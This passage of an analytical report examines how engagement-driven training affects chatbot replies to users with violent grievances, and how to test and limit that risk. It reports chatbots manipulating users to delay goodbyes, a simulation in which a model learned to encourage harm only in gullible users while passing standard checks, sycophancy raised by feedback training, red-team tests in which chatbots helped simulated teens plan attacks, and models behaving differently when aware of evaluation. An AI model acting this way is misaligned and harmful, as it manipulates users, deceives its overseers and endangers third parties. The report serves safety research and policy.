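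| Notifications | Messages him when the app is closed | He thinks about the boss on an evening when he had forgotten him |
| Closing questions | Ends replies with a question | He goes over the scene again |
| Resistance to goodbyes | Answers a farewell with guilt or a teaser | He stays after deciding to stop |

### Training and choosing models by engagement

Meta has described the first two routes in detail. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, explain how the company developed 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each round worked roughly like this:

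1. Meta collected users' conversations and filtered them for safety and privacy.
2. Annotators compared replies by how engaging they were, and a reward model learned their preferences. Other models predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.
3. Meta used these scores to select training examples, and used the annotators' preferences to guide further training.
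4. It gave the new version to a random group of users for a week and compared their use with that of people on the old version.

The comparison measured *breadth*, the average share of days in the test period on which people used the product, and *depth*, how much they used it if they used it at all. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased both, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%.

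Meta also tested each model for safety and tracked "preachy" replies, which fell from about 25% to under 18%. Most users probably welcomed that, but a program that detects moralizing could also penalize a chatbot for telling the fired man that hurting his boss is wrong. None of these measures shows whether an angry person left the conversation calmer.

### How training can single out a few users

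In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in a simulation that a few unusual users can substantially affect a model. They started with a small model that already had safety training and put it in therapy-like conversations about problems including anger and violence. Another model played the users and rated the replies. Some simulated users were gullible and rewarded encouragement to do something harmful, while the rest rewarded sound advice.

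Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage them and to advise everyone else properly. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A company that checked only average behavior would have missed the change.

Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent harmful behavior, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training helped more, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from borderline conversations that passed the filter. Removing the stored user profile didn't help when the user's message still made it clear that they were susceptible.

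No real people took part, and the researchers deliberately created users who rewarded harm. The experiment shows that training on feedback can produce this behavior, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in commercial chatbots.

### Closing questions and goodbyes

The best evidence on goodbyes comes from companion chatbots. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o chat briefly with six apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used an emotional tactic to delay the exit, and the rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, so a chatbot can be friendly without resisting goodbyes.

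The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
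| A teaser ("I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving early | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleading ("I need you!") | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell did, but not because they enjoyed it. The teaser made them curious, and anger helped explain why people in all five groups sent more messages. About three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave. A usage chart would count angry and interested replies alike as engagement.

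The teaser kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit, so a company that watches only usage and cancellations would get no warning. But the study tested paid volunteers in a single conversation and didn't involve violent thoughts.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes the same pressure earlier in the conversation. Companion users reported that their chatbots ended each turn with another question. One man said he felt a bit down, talked about it and felt better, but his companion then asked him to say more about how he was feeling. A similar question could get the fired man thinking about his boss again just as he was letting go.

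*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, cites a definition of a *dark pattern* as a design that benefits the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, whatever the designer intended. By that definition, a closing question can be a dark pattern even if the designer meant it kindly, so the company has to check how its closing questions affect people.

### What OpenAI says it optimizes for

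OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it says it still tracks another measure of engagement, whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

Return visits have influenced OpenAI's decisions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that in tests before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, users of the version that OpenAI released were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found that version too eager to keep conversations going. In October 2025, after a safer model had proved less popular, an internal memo set a goal of 5% more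 daily users by the end of the year.

In December 2025, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Indian newspaper Mint reported that OpenAI's chief executive wanted to use more one-click feedback in training. Such feedback had made GPT-4o more sycophantic and greatly increased daily use. According to the story, he believed the company had dealt with the worst of the problem.

This evidence is about a year old and concerns one company. OpenAI's decision in October 2026 to end some chats in which users fixate on violence is evidence to the contrary, because ending chats reduces usage.

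### Why a nightly grievance looks like success

Suppose the fired man writes to one version of a chatbot about the same scene on all seven nights of a test. With another version, he writes on two nights, then calls his brother and stops. On Meta's measure of breadth, he scores 100% with the first version and 29% with the second. If he also thanks the first version every night, he looks like one of its most satisfied users.

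*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) examined the effects of rewarding an AI for different user behaviors. Rewarding longer user messages increased every measure of distress and elicited rumination. Rewarding signs of progress in therapy increased users' insight but also their negative feelings. Rewarding predicted long-term return had little effect because the predictions barely differed between possible replies. These results are mostly predictions, not observations of real users, but they suggest that quick proxies for engagement, such as message length, are especially risky.

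People like the fired man would have little influence on which version a company releases. If one user in 1,000 broods as he does, and the average user is active on 30% of days, bringing these users back on five extra days a week would increase breadth by only about 0.24%. If a version wins, it is more likely because other users respond to its closing questions and easy agreement, and he then gets the same version. When a company trains on individual conversations, however, the model can learn to treat a small group differently, as it did in the simulation by Williams and colleagues.

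### Limits a company could set

| Limit | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude flagged conversations from engagement figures and preference data | The company gains nothing from his nightly return | Filters miss some grievances, and excluding everything also loses good replies |
| Block releases that handle violent talk worse, even if usage rises | Popularity outweighed testers' doubts in April 2025 | A small decline may be chance, and a block delays other improvements |
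| Drop prompts to continue | He can stop when he is ready | Some questions check for danger |
| Suggest breaks | Anger fades if nothing renews it | He can dismiss the suggestion, or it may interrupt him as he admits to a plan |
| Remember risk but not grievances | The chatbot doesn't reopen old injuries | A record of risk is sensitive and may outlast the danger |

Excluding flagged conversations is practical, since Meta already filters users' chats before training on them. But a filter for threats would keep the conversations from nights when the man only complains. The company could exclude all of a flagged user's conversations for several weeks and have trained reviewers choose good replies from them for separate safety training.

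Blocking any release that is less safe than the model it replaces is stricter than setting a minimum standard, because a new model can pass a safety test and still do worse than the old one. Ordinary user tests are too small to reveal such a decline. If one user in 1,000 voices violent thoughts, a test with 100,000 people includes only 100 such users, and a rise from five endorsements of violence to eight could easily be chance. The company would do better to compare both versions on the same large set of prepared conversations.

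The rule against prompts to continue needs an exception for danger. If the man writes, "I'm going to his house now. Bye," the chatbot should try to keep him talking and help him reach someone. It should never keep him talking just to prolong the session, so when he says he is going to bed, it can just say good night.

In August 2025, OpenAI added break reminders, which appear as a pop-up that users can dismiss to keep chatting. Its announcement gave no evidence that the reminders change what people do next. Another reason to try them is that OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A reminder during violent talk should come at a natural pause, after the chatbot has asked about intent.

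Memory is the hardest limit to set. If the chatbot keeps no record, it can't detect that the man is back for the twentieth night, and he has to tell the whole story again, which is a kind of rehearsal. It could instead store that he lost his job in the spring, has described the same scene on 12 nights, said he wouldn't act, and trusts his brother. It should leave out "his boss holds him in contempt", because the chatbot may have supplied that interpretation. He should be able to see the record and correct it. But if users can also delete the record, someone planning an attack can remove the warning signs.

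### Why less time is also a poor target

A company could try to avoid these problems by rewarding short conversations, but a chatbot can shorten a conversation by refusing to talk. The model that politely withdrew as people disclosed more suicide risk might have scored well on that target. If the fired man is about to leave for his boss's house, an hour of conversation while his brother drives over could be the best outcome.

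Heavy use is still a reason to look more closely. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. This is only a correlation, since people who are already lonely may use it more. For violent conversations, it would be more useful to track whether users move from the violent scene to subjects such as their rent, a brother or a legal claim than to count the minutes they spend talking.

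### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have safety protocols, such as directing people who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. It also adds protections for minors and lets injured people sue, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains. Annual reporting begins on July 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

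New York's AI companion law has no reporting requirement, but the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. New York and Washington require a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to an AI, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). A user could go over a grievance for hours between reminders, and knowing that the listener is a machine may not make him stop.

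Washington and Oregon passed chatbot laws in March 2026 that take effect on January 1, 2027. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that both go further than California's law by covering engagement optimization. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, Washington's law restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" for minors, such as imitating a romantic partner or presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. Those restrictions wouldn't protect the fired man, who is an adult. A rule about manipulative messages also wouldn't by itself stop a company from choosing its models based on how often users return.

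Other states have followed. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, although it names only eleven. It describes their crisis protocols as covering suicidal thoughts, self-harm "or other crisis situations". Each law's wording may determine whether a wish to hurt someone else counts as such a crisis.

These laws may also reach general chatbots. Washington's definition, which resembles California's, begins with any AI system that has "a natural language interface", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The definition depends on what a system does rather than how the company markets it. A company that sells a general assistant should check whether the assistant's memory and personality features make it subject to the companion rules.

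## Testing whether a chatbot raises or lowers the risk

A company could do everything recommended so far and still not know whether its chatbot makes the fired man more or less likely to hurt his boss. Finding out takes five steps:

1. Choose scenarios, including harmless ones.
2. Have a person or another model play each user over many turns.
3. Score every reply.
4. Check that different raters give the same reply the same score.
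5. Measure how the conversations affect real people.

Most published tests stop before the fifth step, so they show how chatbots behave but not what happens to their users.

### Choosing scenarios

Dukić and colleagues audited how ten chatbots responded to hatred of Jews, women and migrants. For each group, they wrote opening prompts for a curious user, a convinced user and a user who wanted to act. Two analysts each held a ten-turn conversation with every chatbot for each of the nine combinations of group and user, which produced 1,800 replies.

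The fired man's grievance is against one person, so he fits none of the nine until he starts blaming migrants. A test of how chatbots handle violent thoughts would need to include him, along with the mother who has intrusive thoughts, the man who thinks his neighbors are poisoning him, and the novelist. If the test included no harmless users, a chatbot could pass by refusing to talk to anyone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) addresses this problem by reporting how safely the model handles harmful requests together with how helpful it is with legitimate ones. Astra did better on both than earlier models.

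### Playing the user over many turns

In the audit, the analysts opened each conversation with two fixed prompts and then followed a loose script. They rated the risk of each reply from 1 (none) to 5 (critical). Across the nine mainstream chatbots, the average rating rose from 1.6 on turn 1 to 2.1 on turn 10. The researchers analyzed the tenth chatbot, Gab.ai's Arya, separately because its replies were so risky throughout.

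| Chatbot | Average risk | Change from first turn to tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Arya | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Nomi (companion) | 2.2 | +1.5 |
| Replika (companion) | 2.2 | +0.8 |
| Meta AI | 1.8 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek | 1.4 | +0.5 |
| ChatGPT | 1.4 | +0.3 |
| Grok | 1.3 | +0.1 |
| Claude | 1.1 | 0.0 |

An average of 2.1 still counts as low risk, but the scores behind it varied widely. Nomi sometimes rejected an extremist claim early in a conversation but adopted it by the tenth turn. A good first reply to the fired man is therefore only weak evidence that later replies will be good.

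The analysts may have caused some of the increase. When a chatbot gave a harmful or inconsistent answer, they could write their own prompts to press it further, so one bad answer could lead to harder questions. Researchers can check for this by also running a fixed script that doesn't become more extreme. If risk still rises, the analysts' choices can't be the reason. But by the sixth turn, the next line of a fixed script may no longer make sense as a reply to the chatbot.

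Companion chatbots averaged 2.0 and general-purpose ones 1.5. The researchers tested only three companions, and one, Character.ai, scored 1.6, lower than Gemini or Meta AI. They also set up the companions as friends who were "judgement-free", edgy and loyal, among other traits. That is a realistic way to use a companion, but it makes it hard to tell whether the product or the assigned personality caused the extra risk.

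Chatbots did not become more careful as users moved closer to action. Among the mainstream ones, average risk was 1.8 with curious users, 1.6 with convinced users and 1.7 with users who wanted to act. None of the ten encouraged violence, but nine mainstream replies to users who wanted to act were vague about violence or treated it as a possible outcome.

### Scoring replies

The analysts sorted each reply into one of seven main types. They recorded emotional validation, a form of acknowledgment, as a separate feature that could accompany any type.

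| Type of reply | Share of replies | Average risk | With emotional validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user and gives detailed guidance or resources | 37% | 1.2 | 21.6% |
| Challenges the user without them | 13% | 1.4 | 30.5% |
| Refuses to engage | 2% | 1.6 | 5.9% |
| Rebuts, by offering counterarguments without taking a side | 13% | 1.8 | 38.8% |
| Deflects | 6% | 1.9 | 21.1% |
| Validates the user's view uncritically | 19% | 2.6 | 26.4% |
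| Encourages or escalates | 9% | 4.2 | 4.3% |

Emotional validation accompanied 38.8% of rebuttals but only 4.3% of escalations. A scorer who treated emotional validation as a warning sign would have marked down about 94 rebuttals and caught 7 escalations. This is good evidence that designers should score emotional validation and endorsement separately.

The 4.3% mostly reflects Arya, which wrote about 138 of the 163 escalations. According to the audit's tables, the other nine chatbots wrote 25, of which 3 (12%) included emotional validation. The audit's text gives 48, perhaps because it counts replies in which escalation was a secondary feature. The contrast with rebuttals remains, but it is based on very few replies. Emotional validation also doesn't prove that a reply is safe, since about a quarter of the replies that simply agreed with the user included it.

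The scale doesn't measure whether a reply helps, which matters for the fired man. When an analyst accused Jews of complicity in crimes in Gaza, Replika thanked the analyst for a pair of jeans. A reply like that may score as fairly safe because it endorses nothing, but it would ignore a man who had just admitted to a plan. For violent conversations, raters need a second score for what the reply did to help, such as asking about intent.

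### Helping with a plan and encouraging one

In *Killer Apps*, published in March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested whether chatbots would help someone who had already decided on violence. Researchers set up accounts for two 13-year-olds, one in the United States and one in Ireland, and took ten chatbots through 18 scenarios that included attacks on schools, politicians and places of worship, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. They collected 720 replies.

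Particle.news' *New Report Finds Most Major Chatbots Aided Teens in Planning Violent Attacks* reports that about 75% of replies gave practical help and 12% discouraged violence. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its replies and, according to the news site DIGIT, refused in 68%, so at least 8% of its replies must have argued against the attack without refusing to help.

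CCDH found only seven cases of explicit encouragement, all from Character.AI, according to a copy of its findings in *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*. That is about 1% of replies, compared with roughly 540 replies that gave practical help.

Encouragement can affect whether a person wants to act, while practical help affects whether they are able to. A company can reduce practical help by training its model to withhold certain information and by filtering replies. But encouragement such as "Nobody could blame you" contains no information to withhold, so preventing it depends on which replies the company rewards in training.

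A chatbot that passes a test for one kind of failure can still fail a test for another. None of ChatGPT's replies in the audit by Dukić and colleagues scored 4 or 5, yet CCDH found that ChatGPT gave practical help in most of its replies. The two tests may have used different versions of ChatGPT, but they also tested it on different things. CCDH's simulated users had made up their minds before the first message, so its results can't show whether a chatbot would have led them to that decision.

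The companies mostly replied that the results were out of date. Meta said it had made an unspecified "fix". Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's responses, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced newer models. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers and said conversations with its characters are fictional, according to The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence*.

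Later tests suggest the problem has not gone away. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five AI models failed an October 2026 safety test by Tech Against Terrorism, a group that works with technology companies. In November, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all helped federal investigators who posed as ordinary users.

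### Checking that raters agree

DeepSeek ended one reply in CCDH's test with cheerful good wishes for the attack. CCDH apparently did not count this as explicit encouragement, but another rater easily could. If raters disagree about such replies, a chatbot's score may change just because different people read the transcripts.

The percentage of replies on which raters agree can be misleading when bad replies are rare. Suppose two raters each mark 90% of replies as safe. Even if they chose at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

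kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the raters agreed on 90% of replies, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The raters would often disagree about the replies that matter, even with 90% agreement overall.

Dukić and colleagues had both analysts score every reply independently and then settle their differences in discussion. In fewer than 100 cases, the analysts couldn't agree and averaged their scores. The procedure is careful, but the audit doesn't report how often the analysts agreed before they talked.

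A language model can score far more replies than people can, but the coding errors in the study by Moore and colleagues showed that it needs the same check. A company that scores replies with a model should have people read every reply the model marks as endorsing violence and a random sample of the rest.

### Developers' tests of harm to others

A company can test whether its chatbot uses what a person wrote in an earlier chat, but outsiders usually can't. If the fired man writes on Monday about hurting his boss and asks on Tuesday about his boss's working hours, Tuesday's question looks ordinary without Monday's chat.

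OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries" that carry this information over. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which comes close to recording the man's risk without his grievance. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

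OpenAI then tested ChatGPT on simulated high-risk conversations and measured how often it gave the intended safe reply.

| | Improvement for harm to others | Improvement for suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 16% | 50% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 52% | 39% |

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so these figures are hard to interpret. If the improvement is relative, a 16% gain could mean that safe replies rose from 50% to 58%, or from 80% to 93%. The smaller gain for harm to others within a conversation could mean that the training worked less well on those cases, or that ChatGPT already handled them better.

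The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters here because a summary that turned "I keep imagining it" into "he plans to do it" would skew every later reply toward suspicion. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with the summaries and those written without them.

OpenAI has more detailed benchmarks for delusion and emotional crisis. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model on difficult conversations, with another model grading the replies. The table shows how often each version's replies stayed within OpenAI's rules.

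| Subject | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Intent to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 78.2% | 83.4% |
| Threatening harassment | 65.3% | 70.6% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The scores for delusion and reliance rose most, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI neglected violence. The October update was specifically about distress, and the August scores were bound to be low because OpenAI built these tests from cases that its existing models handled badly. The table shows that a model can improve more at handling emotional crises than at handling violence. A chatbot can also follow the rules without helping anyone.

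Newer results for the voice model GPT-Live-1 have the same emphasis. OpenAI reports scores of 0.84 for mental health and 0.98 for self-harm, but none of the eight categories is specifically about wanting to hurt someone else.

The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra comes closer. It describes tests using conversations that reveal a violent intention only when read as a whole, with and without information from earlier chats. OpenAI reports significant gains on all of these tests. It also acknowledges that a model's awareness of being evaluated limits what can be learned from the company's separate alignment tests. The violence tests could have the same limitation, since a model that recognizes a simulated user may respond more carefully than it would to the fired man.

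### From safer replies to less violence

How raters score a reply depends on their theory of what reduces violence. Dukić and colleagues rated refusals to engage as fairly low in risk, but they also argue that cutting a user off doesn't reduce the danger, because the user can go to another chatbot. If they are right about that, a company could improve its score by having its chatbot refuse more often, without making anyone safer. Raters can't tell from transcripts alone whether a refusal reduces the danger, because that depends on what the user does afterwards.

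The obvious solution is to assign people at random to different chatbots and count violent acts. Suppose that among people who voice violent thoughts, 1 in 10,000 would commit a serious violent act within a year, and that a better chatbot would halve this to 1 in 20,000. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

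where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% *power*). With rates of 0.0001 and 0.00005, this is 7.84 × 0.00015 / 0.0000000025, or about 470,000 people per group. Among all 940,000, the researchers would expect only about 71 violent acts, 47 in one group and 24 in the other.

If the police learned of only half the acts, both recorded rates would halve, and the trial would need twice as many people. Even OpenAI might struggle to recruit enough. If 1 in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users voiced violent thoughts, that would be 900,000 people, which is too few even if all of them let researchers link their chats to complete police records.

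### A trial that researchers could run

A smaller trial could measure outcomes that come before violence. Twardawski and colleagues managed to recruit people with real grievances for their experiment on imagined revenge, so a chatbot trial could probably do the same. It could work like this:

1. Recruit adults who are still angry at someone who wronged them and who sometimes imagine revenge.
2. Have a clinician interview each one. Anyone with a plan, a current intention to act, recent violence or signs of psychosis gets help from a person instead of entering the trial. So does anyone whom the other person is hurting.
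3. Randomly assign the rest to one of three chatbots for four conversations over two weeks. One acknowledges their feelings and then questions the case for revenge. Another only acknowledges their feelings. The third talks about an unrelated subject for the same length of time, which shows how much anger would have faded anyway.
4. Measure the outcomes before the first conversation, straight after the last, two days later and a month later. Interviewers shouldn't know which chatbot a person used.

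| Outcome | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | Ratings while thinking about the other person | Can fall while the wish for revenge stays |
| Wish for revenge | Agreement with statements about making the person pay | People may hide it |
| Intent | A direct question about whether they mean to hurt anyone | Few will say yes |
| Help-seeking | Whether they contacted a friend, counselor, union or lawyer, and when | Some people don't need help |

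The researchers should name one main outcome in advance, or they could pick whichever of the four outcomes happened to improve. The wish for revenge is a good choice because it is closer to violence than anger is and common enough to measure. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups takes about 390 people in each. If a fifth dropped out, the trial would need 490 per group, or 1,470 across the three groups.

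A trial of that size probably couldn't detect a change in intent. If 5% of one group said they meant to hurt someone, researchers would need about 900 people per group to show that a chatbot halved that share. They should still ask about intent, because anyone who says yes needs immediate help, and a cluster of such answers in one group would be a reason to stop the trial.

The trial leaves out a chatbot that endorses revenge, because it would be unethical to deliberately strengthen someone's wish to hurt a real person. It can therefore show whether good replies help, but not how much harm bad ones do. Researchers could study endorsement more safely by using minor quarrels, as Cheng and colleagues did, or by comparing users before and after a company replaces a sycophantic model. A company could also give randomly chosen users a new safeguard first, such as OpenAI's rule on ending chats.

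Even without that group, the trial puts someone at risk who never agreed to take part. The fired man can consent to talk to an experimental chatbot about his boss, but nobody will have asked the boss. An independent safety board should therefore consider the interests of the people whom participants are angry at, and have the power to stop the trial. It would also need these safeguards:

- Before anyone consents, the researchers explain who reads the chats and what would make them contact the police or the person at risk.
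- A trained person follows each conversation as it happens and can take over from the chatbot.
- A clinician is available throughout the trial and for a month afterwards.
- The chatbots never ask participants to describe an attack.
- The board checks the results after every 100 participants and stops any version that increases intent.

Telling participants when confidentiality ends may make some of them hold back, but it should affect all three groups alike, so the comparison would still be fair. The screening is a bigger limit on what the trial can show, because it would exclude anyone who has already chosen a day for an attack. A chatbot that calms people who are merely angry might not help someone with such a plan.
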